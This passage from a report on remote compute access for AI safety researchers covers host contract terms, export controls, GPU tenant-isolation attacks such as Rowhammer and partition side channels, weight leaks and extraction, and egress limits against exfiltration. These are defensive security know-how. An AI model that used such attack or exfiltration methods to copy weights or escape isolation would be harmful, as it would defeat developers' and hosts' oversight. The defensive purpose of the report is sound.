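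A separate clause restricts firmware research: users must not "reverse engineer, copy, licence or distribute to any person any software" that forms part of the system, unless an open-source licence explicitly permits it. NVIDIA's licence for CUDA, the software through which programs use its accelerators, has long had a similar ban on reverse engineering. Since 2022 NVIDIA has published the source code for part of its Linux driver under open-source licences, and Bristol's exception should let a user study that part. Much of the firmware inside the accelerator is still closed, and a team that wants to reverse-engineer it needs NVIDIA's permission or a legal exemption, whoever owns the server.

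It is harder to tell whether the rules allow tests of harmful outputs. The University of Bristol forbids using the system for a list of illegal or immoral purposes, including "offensive, obscene, abusive, menacing, defamatory or insulting behaviour". A team might prompt a model to write thousands of abusive messages to train a filter that catches them. There is a good argument that the clause doesn't apply, because the team's purpose is to prevent abuse, but the wording doesn't explicitly protect research. A team studying whether a model can write malware faces the same doubt, because users also agree not to misuse the system by sending malicious software.

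A research team's best protection is its project description. Users may run only work that matches the description they gave the university, so a team that plans to generate abusive text or malware should say so there. If the university approves a frank description, it will have a much harder time claiming later that it never agreed to the work, although approval isn't a formal exemption.

The University of Bristol limits its own liability to £1,000 in most cases, but the user's institution must cover the university's costs from third-party claims over the user's activities, with no stated limit. The user's institution is also responsible for everything done under the account, whether or not anyone authorised it. A team that gives an AI agent hacking tools therefore accepts responsibility for whatever the agent attacks.

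Commercial clouds are more permissive about security testing in some respects. In 2025, Amazon's policy allowed customers to try to break into their own virtual machines without asking first, but not to attack Amazon's underlying systems or other customers. This suits a team testing whether a model can hack a practice server the team has set up, but doesn't help a team studying the barrier between customers, which belongs to Amazon.

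Oracle's standard cloud agreement has also barred customers from running or publishing performance tests of the service. Read literally, that could cover a study of power use or performance counters, because the results are performance measurements. A researcher should get written consent before renting the server, when Oracle has more reason to agree because it wants the sale.

### The duty to publish

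Public programmes usually want results published, which can be a problem when the result is a working attack. LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, is the strictest of these hosts. Under its *General Terms of Use* (2026), "research results must be released publicly, preferably for peer review", unless the parties agree otherwise. NAIRR also requires open research products.

A team that discovers how to strip the safeguards from a widely used model may not want to publish the exact steps, at least until developers have had time to respond. The University of Bristol's wording requires users to disseminate "useful results" to the public and to others who can benefit, so a team could argue that it meets this duty by describing the method in a public paper and giving the exact steps only to developers. On LUMI or through NAIRR, the team should negotiate a delay or a partial release before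 starting, and record the agreement in writing.

Requirements to publish also limit which models a team can use. A company that lends a confidential model for testing may insist on approving what the team publishes. If the team runs that model on a public machine, the company's terms can conflict with the publication requirement for using the machine.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban researchers who follow certain rules. Software security has had such promises for years, often as part of schemes that pay people to report flaws. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop that Stanford, MIT and Princeton researchers helped to organise called for the same protection for outside evaluators of AI, according to the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker.

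Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that people who test software for flaws know whom to tell about them and when, but AI researchers often don't. A flaw in a model's interface can affect the developer and every company that has built a product on it, and there is no settled practice for whom to tell first. The workshop was about testing models, so its recommendations might not protect someone who probes the hardware the models run on.

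Existing law gives researchers partial protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. An exemption from US copyright law also lets researchers bypass digital locks for such work if they own the device or have permission from the system's operator. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to grant a further exemption for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI. In the EU, a lawful user of a program may observe and test how it works even if the contract forbids it, though that right generally doesn't cover decompiling the program to look for flaws.

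These protections concern prosecution and copyright, and don't oblige a host to keep an account open. The University of Bristol can end access if it decides someone's work poses a security risk. For anything beyond ordinary use, a researcher needs a letter of permission from the host. The letter should name the people, machines, techniques and dates, guarantee that no other tenants are present, and state who will receive the findings. If the work involves closed firmware, the researcher also needs a letter from the chip maker, because the host can't grant permission on its behalf.

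### Whether remote use is an export

A host in Stockholm or Bristol has to consider US law because the chips are American designs. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which control where such chips can go.

The regulations restrict shipping an advanced accelerator to China, but they generally don't restrict renting one to a Chinese customer over a network. The law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) that the law covers exports, re-exports and transfers of an item, and the accelerator doesn't move when someone logs in. Cloud companies have operated on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

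Two exceptions matter to researchers. If a remote user can open controlled technical information on the machine, such as unpublished chip designs, that access can count as an export to the user's country. US citizens and companies may need a licence to support certain foreign activities. BIS guidance from May 2025 gave the example of providing computing power to train a model while knowing that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

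Congress may remove the general freedom to offer remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. Freshfields thought the bill had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. A host should check the bill's status before signing any agreement that runs into 2027.

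The act would let BIS require licences for remote access, but wouldn't itself ban anyone from logging in. BIS would decide which chips, countries and uses to cover. The House version limits this power to cases where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, a test quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate text may cover fewer services. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

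As Freshfields summarises the bill, remote access means that a foreign person uses a network to reach an item from somewhere other than the item's location. That could include foreign people already in the United States, such as a French researcher in Boston who logs in to a cluster in Texas. It would also seem to include a foreign visitor at a terminal in a company's office if the servers are in another building, as they often are for on-site access. BIS could leave such cases alone, and the sponsors say their target is Chinese companies, but bringing a researcher to the host's office might not take them outside the law.

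In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train certain large models. It had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. Many hosts check identity anyway, to guard against fraud and to screen for sanctions.

### European hosts and American rules

European hosts have treated remote use more strictly than US law does. SNIC, which used to coordinate Sweden's research computers, told users that logging in from outside the EU, the European Economic Area and Switzerland counted as an export. NAISS, which replaced SNIC, says in *Export Control and Sanctions* (2026) that its current limits come from political sanctions, contracts with suppliers, and European and Swedish controls on technology with both civilian and military uses.

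Suppliers' contracts require Sweden's NAISS to follow US export restrictions and sanctions, and NAISS passes the obligation on to its users. CSC, the Finnish national computing centre, has the same arrangement, described in its *Export restrictions and sanctions*. CSC also warns that research results and the expertise people gain from the work can be subject to control.

Hosts have been tightening these terms. LUMI required all its users to accept new terms by 12 April 2026, mainly because of changes to their responsibilities under export and sanctions law. CSC has strengthened its monitoring to block connections from sanctioned countries. A user who logs in while visiting family in one of those countries could lose access in the middle of an experiment.

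### When a visit is an export

US law can treat a researcher's on-site visit as an export, even if nothing is sent across a border. If someone in the United States reveals controlled technology to a foreign person, this counts as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Letting a visitor inspect equipment closely enough to learn how it works can count as revealing it, as can explaining it aloud.

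"Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A visitor doesn't learn such information by typing prompts at a terminal or walking past a rack of servers. But an engineer who shows the visitor confidential circuit diagrams, or the unpublished source code of a chip's firmware, may well be releasing technology. The rule doesn't cover published information or most university research intended for publication. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

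A similar rule applies outside the United States. If a British host shows controlled American technology to an Indian visitor, US law may treat this as a re-export to India. Whether either kind of release requires a licence depends on the technology and the visitor's nationality. The US chip controls of 2022 exempted deemed exports from some of their requirements. The host's export-control office has to classify the material before the visit.

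For security, many hosts prefer supervised on-site access to remote access. But under current US export law, remote access is often simpler, because the user gets computing power without seeing how the machine works. Hands-on research carries the most export risk, since its purpose is often to learn how the machine works.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreign nationals in the US and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, because it had no other easy way to comply. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the episode and attributes the order partly to a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

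The directive concerned models, so it did not stop a foreign researcher from using an accelerator for other work. Travelling to Anthropic's office would not have helped a foreign researcher who was studying those two models, because the order also applied inside the United States. RUSI's commentary describes a letter in which technology and security executives asked the government to lift the controls, and stresses that non-American users had lost a frontier model overnight.

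A foreign team can reduce this risk by designing its study around an open model and using the closed one as an addition. The team can then finish the study even if the government or the developer cuts off the closed model partway through. Some questions can't be answered on an open model, and a team studying one of them should agree with the developer in advance on what happens to its partial results if access ends.

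### An Iranian student's application

Suppose an Iranian citizen is studying for a doctorate at a British university. She wants to spend three months remotely examining the internals of a public trillion-parameter model, then visit the host for a week to study how the servers' power use changes as the model runs.

She cannot use NAIRR because she does not work through a US organisation. The British Gateway route is more promising. Her supervisor, whose contract is long enough, leads the application and lists her as a team member under her university email address. Her project fits easily within 10,000 GPU hours.

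The University of Bristol's terms could then exclude her, because a project leader may create accounts only for "employees" of the institutions on the grant, and many British doctoral students are not employees. The university may well interpret the word generously, but her supervisor should ask.

Her nationality may also affect her access. The University of Bristol warns that British regulations, sanctions and US export rules control use of the system by nationals of certain countries, but it doesn't list the countries or say that it will refuse their nationals. The supervisor should therefore ask Bristol about this before writing the application, and describe the model, the purpose and the plan to publish. If Bristol approves, she may send and receive data only from the locations named in its checks. She must not log in from Tehran over the holidays, even to see whether a job has finished.

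She would get different answers elsewhere in Europe:

| Host | Condition that affects her |
|---|---|
| GWDG, Göttingen | Restricts access for people whose country of origin is on its sanctions map |
| LRZ, near Munich | Requires a declaration that the research is not for military use |
| HLRS, Stuttgart | Requires a US Commerce Department licence for Iranian nationals, on a form for commercial clients that dates its country list to February 2020 |
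| LUMI, Finland | Excludes people on sanctions lists, people affiliated with organisations operating in sanctioned countries, and use from those countries |

The conditions come from GWDG's *Export Control*, LRZ's *Export Control Regulation Declaration*, HLRS's *User Admission Application for Commercial Clients* and LUMI's *Export restrictions and sanctions* (2026). LUMI looks like her best alternative. Her British university can probably apply through EuroHPC, and the conditions listed here depend on her affiliation and location. If she still holds an unpaid post at a university in Iran, she would have to give it up or apply elsewhere.

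The week in Bristol needs a separate decision. If she reads figures at a terminal from the host's existing sensors, she learns how much power the model draws and probably receives no controlled technology. If an engineer explains the power circuits using the manufacturer's confidential diagrams, the conversation may count as a re-export to Iran under US law. The host can avoid this by agreeing on the list of documents beforehand and briefing the engineer, who may otherwise reveal too much in answer to a casual question.

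She could also drop the visit and ask the host to send her the sensor readings. She would lose the chance to notice something unexpected in the machine room, but her doctorate would no longer depend on a second approval.

### Nationality, affiliation and location

Hosts have practical reasons to check nationality. A university that breaks its supplier's export terms could lose support for the whole machine, which would hurt every other user. Hosts also can't easily tell from a running program whether someone is doing civilian or military work. A government can put pressure on its citizens abroad, particularly if their families are still at home. If CSC is right that expertise can be subject to control, the host can't recover it after the researcher leaves.

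The rules of the German hosts GWDG and LRZ weaken the case for excluding people by nationality alone. Both cite the same EU regulation on technology with military uses, but GWDG restricts access by country of origin, while LRZ asks for a declaration about the project. If both are complying with the regulation, it doesn't require GWDG's stricter policy, although GWDG may have supplier contracts or local risks that LRZ lacks.

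Publication further weakens the case for excluding people by nationality. Public hosts often require users to publish their results, and anyone in a sanctioned country can read the papers. Excluding an Iranian student from an interpretability study therefore denies her computing power and practical experience but doesn't keep the findings from Iran. Computing power and experience are worth withholding if she works for a military laboratory, but her affiliation is better evidence of that than her nationality.

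Turning away a qualified researcher also harms safety research, because the host does not learn of any flaws that person would have found. RUSI predicts that restrictions on American models will push other countries towards their own models and Chinese open ones, over which American developers and evaluators would have less influence. Neither RUSI nor the hosts' rules give figures for how often foreign researchers have misused access or how many of them hosts have turned away.

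On this evidence, a host should check every applicant's affiliation, location and sanctions status, and refuse people by nationality only where the law or a supplier contract requires it. In other cases, the host can review the project more closely if the applicant's nationality is sensitive, as LRZ does. A signed declaration won't stop someone who is willing to lie, so the host should also confirm the affiliation with the institution and check that the jobs the researcher runs match the approved project.

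## Separating outside users from the rest of a remote system

A host can check an applicant's affiliation and project before admitting them, but those checks don't control who later uses the login. Someone who steals a doctoral student's password can reach the same parts of the machine as the student. The kind of access the host originally set up determines which parts those are.

### From a job queue to a whole server

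Hosts offer five main kinds of remote access, described here roughly in order of privilege. Many setups combine several kinds, for example by running containers through a job queue.

On most public supercomputers, researchers submit jobs to a queue. A scheduling program picks a machine, starts the job under the researcher's ordinary user account and stops it when its time runs out. The researcher can run nearly any program that works without administrator rights, but can't change the driver or turn on performance counters. User accounts and file permissions keep users apart, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces both. A kernel flaw that gives a researcher administrator rights exposes every job on the machine. It often exposes the shared storage too, because an administrator on one machine can pose as other users.

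A container lets researchers bring their own software, including versions of libraries that the host hasn't installed. Separation still depends on the shared kernel and on the software that connects each container to the GPU. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described a flaw in NVIDIA's version of that software that let a malicious container gain administrator control of the whole machine. Until a host installed NVIDIA's fix, anyone allowed to start their own container could potentially do this.

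With a virtual machine, researchers get their own kernel and GPU driver and can install what they like. The hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, keeps them separate. It exposes much less to attack than a kernel does, so escapes are rarer, but a successful one puts every virtual machine on the server at risk. Hosts usually assign whole GPUs to each virtual machine and rely on the IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of main memory a device can read or write, to stop one customer's GPU from reading another customer's memory.

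Partitioning a GPU makes it cheaper to use without giving the researcher more control. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one accelerator into up to seven parts, each with its own share of memory and processing. The hardware keeps the memory separate, but partitions may still share a driver and some smaller circuits. If the separation fails, the other tenants are exposed. Some hosts skip partitions and let tenants take turns on the whole GPU, which leaves their data in the same memory.

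Bare metal gives the researcher access to the kernel, the driver, the counters and possibly some of the firmware. Network switches separate the researcher from other machines, but a badly configured switch could let the researcher reach the baseboard management controllers of other servers. The host also has to clean the server between tenants, because one tenant's changes can otherwise carry over to the next. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM, made a harmless change to the firmware of its baseboard management controller and returned the server. When Eclypsium rented the same server again, the change was still there.

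### Attacks on GPU memory

Hosts that put several tenants on one GPU assume that no tenant can read or change another's memory. Since 2025, academic researchers have used a technique called Rowhammer to show that this assumption is false on some cards. Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Reading one row very rapidly can drain charge from the rows beside it until a bit there changes, so a program can alter data it has no permission to touch. Researchers have known about this effect in computers' main memory since 2014, but separate graphics cards use different memory chips, and nobody had shown the effect in those chips before 2025.

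Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) tested three NVIDIA GPUs in *GPUHammer*. They flipped eight bits across four banks (sections of a memory chip) on the RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. They flipped none on the A100, a data-centre accelerator, or on a laptop RTX 3080. The attacker needed only ordinary user rights on a GPU that they and another tenant took turns using.

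Changing one bit can ruin a model. In a common 16-bit format, a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 if the top bit of its exponent changes from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues changed single bits in five image-recognition models, making 50 attempts on each. In the worst attempt on each model, accuracy fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% or less. Two of the four bit positions they tried affected only the less important digits of a weight, and changing them barely affected accuracy.

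NVIDIA confirmed the problem and advised customers to turn on ECC, an error-correcting code. On these cards, ECC appears to repair any single wrong bit in a 16-byte block and to detect two. Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. This overhead is modest for a shared machine, but many hosts leave ECC off.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The paper's own attack on the A6000 started from the same ordinary user rights and went much further. It targeted the GPU's page tables, which determine what physical memory each program can use. A program that corrupted its own page table could read and write all the memory on the card. The team used this to copy another program's secret encryption keys and to extract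 a language model's weights. They also altered one instruction in a widely used mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of models that relied on it to zero.

Lin and colleagues then used the compromised GPU to corrupt NVIDIA's driver on the main processor and gained administrator rights over the whole computer, even with the IOMMU on. The attack works when the attacker is the machine's only tenant. A host that gives a researcher a container on an otherwise empty A6000 server with ECC off should therefore assume the researcher could become its administrator.

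Two similar attacks published in 2026, GeForge (Junpeng Wan and colleagues) and GDDRHammer (Yichang Hu and colleagues), also gave an ordinary user control of the computer, but only with the IOMMU off, a common setting on Ubuntu Linux. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the A6000, GeForge changed 2.2 bits per memory bank, close to GPUHammer's 2, while GDDRHammer changed about 95. ECC could still stop all of these attacks, because the changed bits were too sparse for two or three to fall in one block.

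GPUThor removed that protection. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues changed more than 14,000 bits per bank on the A6000, and they also succeeded on the A4000, A4500 and A5000. At that density, some blocks contain two or three wrong bits. With ECC on, two wrong bits in a block stop every program on the A6000 until someone resets the card. The team caused about one such crash an hour, which they estimate would take a cloud server offline for about five and a half hours a day. Three wrong bits can cause ECC to change the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. After four days of preparation, the team needed less than two minutes to gain full access to the A6000's memory with ECC on, and from there they took over the computer.

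*GPUThor*'s results apply to a narrow group of cards. Lin and colleagues changed no bits on the newer workstation and server cards they tried, including the L4, the L40 and the RTX 6000 Ada. They searched only one gigabyte of memory on each, so a more thorough search might find bits that can be changed.

### A leak between partitions

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies the GH200, the chip in Isambard-AI. The GH200 joins a processor to an accelerator with stacked memory. It counts how often the accelerator reads each part of main memory and moves frequently read data closer to the accelerator. Tenants in separate MIG partitions share these counters and the driver that responds to them, so one tenant's activity slightly changes the timing that another can measure.

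Nazaraliyev and colleagues could identify with about 90% accuracy, from timing alone, which language model a neighbour was running. They estimated the length of the text it was processing to within about five tokens on average. They could also learn something about a neighbour who was using only the main processor. The attacker needed only a container on their own partition, without administrator rights. The attack didn't let them read or change the neighbour's data.

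Two cooperating programs in different partitions can use the same effect to pass messages at about 8,500 bits per second. At that speed, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 30 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take 0.03 seconds. A host that relies on partitions to stop programs from leaking secrets should therefore worry more about keys and passwords than about weights.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require tenants to share it. NVIDIA's argument about coarseness is reasonable when the neighbour is running a public benchmark, but when an evaluator is testing an unreleased model, the model's identity and the hours of testing may be confidential.

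The table gives the conditions for each attack and the defences. The last defence is an inference from how the attack works.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | NVIDIA's response | Known defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | Ordinary user rights on a shared GPU; ECC off | Confirmed the problem and advised turning on ECC | ECC; MIG; a whole GPU for each tenant |
| GPUBreach (2026) | Ordinary user rights; ECC off | Said it might update its security notice | ECC; turning off unified memory, which moves data automatically between main and GPU memory |
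| GeForge and GDDRHammer (2026) | Ordinary user rights; ECC and IOMMU off | General advice to turn on ECC | ECC; turning on the IOMMU protects the rest of the computer |
| GPUThor (2026) | Ordinary user rights; works with ECC on | Asked the team to wait until 25 August 2026, when it planned to publish a notice | No complete fix for the affected cards; monitoring error counts can help |
| PAGE404 (2026) | A container on its own MIG partition | Doesn't consider it a security issue | A whole chip for each tenant |

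MIG stops GPUHammer because it keeps two tenants' data out of the same memory bank. GPUBreach corrupts the attacker's own page table, so it doesn't need another tenant's data nearby. Lin and colleagues list the effects of both MIG and confidential computing on GPUBreach as unknown. A host can't assume that a defence against the earlier GPUHammer attack also works against GPUBreach.

### What this means for frontier accelerators

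None of these teams reported changing bits in the stacked memory of a data-centre accelerator. In GPUHammer and GPUThor, Toronto researchers tested the A100 and the A30, both from NVIDIA's 2020–2021 generation, and found no bit flips. Their published tests don't include the H100, the B200 or the B300. PAGE404 is the only attack covered here that succeeded on stacked-memory hardware, and it reveals activity without changing data.

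Stacked memory may not be immune to Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues note that other researchers have produced the effect in an older type of stacked memory, using laboratory equipment instead of a GPU. The A100's memory also corrects some errors internally, which could have hidden single changed bits from the test. Lin and colleagues also read NVIDIA's security notice as suggesting that its Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and B300, may be affected. This evidence makes a Rowhammer attack on an H100 plausible but does not demonstrate one.

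A host with GDDR6 workstation cards should act now by turning on ECC and the IOMMU, keeping strangers from sharing a card, and storing no valuable passwords on the server. These steps matter most for job queues and containers, where the user isn't supposed to be an administrator. A bare-metal tenant already controls the operating system, so taking it over with Rowhammer gains them nothing. Much the same should be true in a virtual machine with its own GPU, because the driver that GPUBreach corrupts is part of the researcher's system. Bare metal has a different weakness, in its firmware, that these attacks don't exploit.

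### RUSI's ratings for infrastructure access

An attacker with a stolen password needs none of this expertise. Simpler failures have the highest infrastructure ratings in a matrix that Hurel and colleagues drew up for RUSI, which rates what could go wrong with each kind of access an evaluator might receive. The ratings came from three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and from consultations with individual experts.

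A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. Medium means that the access makes the harm noticeably easier, and low means that it contributes indirectly. The ratings are only indicative. These are the ones for access to computing infrastructure:

| Risk | Rating | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | High | Infrastructure logins are valuable targets |
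| Access that continues after it should end | High | Infrastructure access is the hardest to detect and revoke |
| Model theft | Medium | Machines running a model can leak information about it |
| Model manipulation | Medium | Tampering with the software that serves a model can change its behaviour |
| Weaponisation, or use of a model to cause real-world harm | Medium | An attacker could use hijacked machines to run a model for harmful purposes at scale |
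| Accidental exposure | Medium | A wrong setting can expose a service to outsiders |
| Capability reconstruction, or learning enough to build a similar model | Low | The access reveals what hardware the model needs |
| Safety bypass | Low | An attack on the infrastructure can get around safeguards in the application |

The high rating for stolen credentials is convincing. Hurel and colleagues describe how, in August 2025, thieves stole access tokens, which let one program log in to another, from the company Salesloft. The thieves used the tokens to copy large volumes of customer data from Salesforce systems, and searched that data for more credentials.

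The evidence for access that continues too long is weaker. The report's example is closer to accidental exposure: a contractor's folder of instructions was open to the public, with no sign of malicious use. The rating still makes sense, because a forgotten account can stay usable for months.

The medium rating for model theft seems too low for some kinds of infrastructure access. The row covers everything from knowing a server's specifications to controlling its network. A researcher with administrator rights on a server that holds unprotected private weights can copy the weights, and Hurel and colleagues rate read access to weights as a high theft risk. A host should use the higher rating in that case.

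Hurel and colleagues cite research beside many of the matrix's entries to show how strong the evidence is, but none in the infrastructure row. They considered only closed models, and the matrix has no column for harm to other users of the same machine. A public computing centre can use the credential ratings, but it needs its own assessment of what a researcher could do to those users.

### Running a three-month project

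Suppose a university lends an eight-H100 server to two outside researchers from 1 March to 31 May. They are studying an open model and need administrator rights to read performance counters, so the university gives them bare-metal access. The controls for credentials and expiry below mostly follow the list in Hurel and colleagues' report. The steps for the machine itself address the risks to other tenants that the matrix omits.

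**Allocating the whole machine** to the researchers leaves no other tenants whose memory they could read or whose work could distort their measurements. This is expensive for a project that needs only one accelerator. At the median advertised price given earlier, 400 hours cost about $1,400 on one H100 and about $11,300 on all eight. As in the earlier budget, the researchers can save money by preparing their code on a smaller machine. In the newest designs, allocating a whole machine could mean allocating a rack.

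Giving each tenant a whole GPU in a shared server is cheaper and keeps tenants' data in separate GPU memory. The tenants still share the rest of the server, so the host should put each one in a separate virtual machine.

The university also puts the server on its own section of the network, where the researchers can't reach any management controller, so they can't restart a frozen server themselves. If it freezes on a Friday night and nobody is on call, they could be without it until Monday.

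A **hardware key** is a small device that the user plugs in or taps to log in. It responds only to the genuine login site, so a fake page can't capture a login that works. Each researcher needs two keys in case one gets lost. The pair costs roughly $100 and takes a few days to arrive. Each researcher also needs a separate account, so that the university can remove one person without locking out the other.

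Hardware keys don't protect a laptop that is already logged in. They also don't work for a program that runs overnight, when nobody is there to tap the key. The university can give such a program a token that allows access only to the folder it needs and expires when the job should finish. Setting this up might take the researchers an afternoon. Copying a permanent password into the program would be quicker, but anyone who found the file could use the password.

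**Accounts should have an end date from the day they are created.** Both accounts expire automatically on 31 May, and each login lasts 12 hours. At the end of March and April, a named member of staff, or a deputy if that person is away, confirms that both researchers still need access. The researchers have to log in every day and request any extension by mid-May, or they could lose access partway through an experiment.

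When an account expires, its running programs and tokens may keep working, so the university should practise revoking access in the first week. Staff create a test account, start a job, issue a token, then disable the account and time how long the job and token keep working. This takes about an hour of the researchers' time. If the job is still running the next morning, the university has found the problem before it needs to revoke a real user's access.

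**The university keeps its main logs where researchers can't change them.** It records logins, the addresses they come from and how much data leaves the server. Researchers with bare-metal access can alter any log on their own machine, so the university relies mainly on records from its network switches and the management controller. It also checks the GPUs' memory-error counts daily where it can. Lin and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise could reveal a Rowhammer attack. They warn that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that some errors never trigger the repair system that administrators would watch.

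Logging takes away some of the researchers' privacy, because the records show when they work and where they connect from. They and the university should agree in writing that the university won't record their prompts or results, and on when it will delete the logs. If their project deliberately causes memory errors, they need to give the university the dates, or staff may shut down the experiment.

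Before 1 March, the university installs known firmware versions on the motherboard, management controller, accelerators and network cards, and records them. It repeats this after 31 May even if the versions match, because altered firmware could report the expected version number. The researchers may lose a day at each end of the project and can't update the firmware without permission, but they get an exact record of the versions, which other people will need to reproduce their measurements.

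The university wipes the server between tenants by erasing the disks, clearing the memory and deleting any saved containers. It must also clear the GPUs, because Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered the outputs of machine-learning models from data left in GPU memory. Researchers can't retrieve a missing file after the wipe. Copying out a large set of activations can take a day or more, so they should finish their last experiment several days before the end date.

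If the university can't do everything at once, it should start with the keys, the expiry dates and the revocation test. They cost little and deal with the two risks that RUSI's experts rated highest. The firmware and wiping steps are essential for bare metal but less urgent for a job queue, where an ordinary user has far less opportunity to leave anything behind.

The university and the researchers can close the project with this checklist:

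- The researchers copy their results and open the files on another machine to check them.
- The university stops every running, queued and scheduled job.
- Staff disable both accounts, end open sessions, and cancel all tokens and login keys.
- Staff remove the researchers from private networks, shared folders, code repositories and chat channels.
- Staff replace any password or key that was stored on the server.
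- The university wipes the server, reinstalls the firmware and compares the versions with its original record.
- The researchers delete any confidential material they received from the university.
- Someone who did not set up the accounts tries the old logins and tokens, then tries them again 30 days later.
- Both sides record the closing date and when the university will delete the logs.

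## Protecting model weights and research data on remote machines

The university in the last example lent its server for work on a public model, so it didn't matter if the researchers kept a copy of the weights. A developer that lets outsiders study a closed model has to keep the weights under its control. The outsiders may also have tests they don't want the developer to see.

The developer can send the researcher a copy of the weights, offer an interface that returns only the model's outputs, run the researcher's code on its own machines beside the model, or run the model and the code together in a confidential computing environment.

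### Handing over a copy

A researcher with a copy of the weights can read and change activations, retrain the model and try to remove its safeguards without the developer seeing the tests. The developer can't take the copy back, so it has to rely on a contract and on the researcher's security.

Meta took this approach with LLaMA, the leaked family of language models mentioned earlier. The four models had 7 to 65 billion parameters, and their licence barred commercial use. About a week after Meta opened applications on 24 February 2023, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked some websites to take copies down, but BitTorrent users send files directly to each other, so there was no central copy to remove. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops.

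In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People who tried it thought it resembled a model that the French company Mistral offered only through an interface. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, and described the file as a compressed and watermarked version of an older model.

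As far as anyone has reported, neither leak involved a break-in at the developer. A watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights, can help a developer work out whose copy leaked. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compared three defences that change the model itself and found watermarking the most promising, because it needs few resources and is reasonably robust. But it only helps after the weights have leaked. Handing over a copy therefore suits a model that the developer could tolerate being published, such as an old one or one it plans to release anyway.

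### Offering an interface to outputs

When researchers query a model through an interface, the weights stay on the developer's machines. Such access is enough for the matched-prompt comparison described earlier, but not for finding out whether a model detects a test when its answers don't show it.

A model's outputs reveal something about its weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used ordinary queries to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. A rival can also train its own model on the answers, although Brown and colleagues note that such copies typically perform much worse than the original. A developer can make both attacks harder by limiting the number of queries and withholding the probabilities behind each answer, but some researchers need those probabilities for precise measurements.

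The researcher's own secrets are more exposed, because the developer's servers receive every prompt in readable form. A contract can forbid the developer to train on the test questions, but the researcher cannot check whether it complies.

### Running the researcher's code beside the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Northeastern University, runs large open models on shared accelerators. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, such as saving the activations at layer 20 or replacing one of them and letting the model continue. NDIF's software sends these instructions to the server, which carries them out while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher chose to save. Several researchers can use the same loaded model, so none of them has to pay alone to keep it in memory.

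NDIF's models are public, so it has no weights to keep secret. A developer could offer the same kind of service for a closed model, and it would support many of the methods that Tlaie and Farrell recommend for outside evaluations. One method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into features a person can interpret more easily. Another is to add a "steering vector" to the activations, for example to push the model towards caution, and measure how its answers change. The service would also support the test-detection study, which can't be done through an interface that gives access only to outputs.

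OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, adds a human check. The researcher develops code against mock data and submits it to the owner of the real data or model. The owner reads the code and, if they approve it, runs it and releases the result. This is slow for exploratory work, where researchers often change the code after seeing a result and each change needs another review. The owner also learns what the researcher is testing.

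The risk to the weights depends on what researchers' code can do. Unrestricted code could return the weights as its results. Blocking direct reads isn't enough, because someone with enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can calculate its weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for keeping out the most capable states, warns that current accelerators also can't stop someone from extracting data by combining individually harmless operations. A list of permitted operations therefore needs to be backed by a limit on how much data can leave.

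### How an egress limit slows theft

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed that developers tightly limit the total data their servers can send out. Because model weights are so large, even an attacker who fully controls the servers may then be unable to get the model out. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had introduced preliminary egress limits by May 2025, and its security systems can also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

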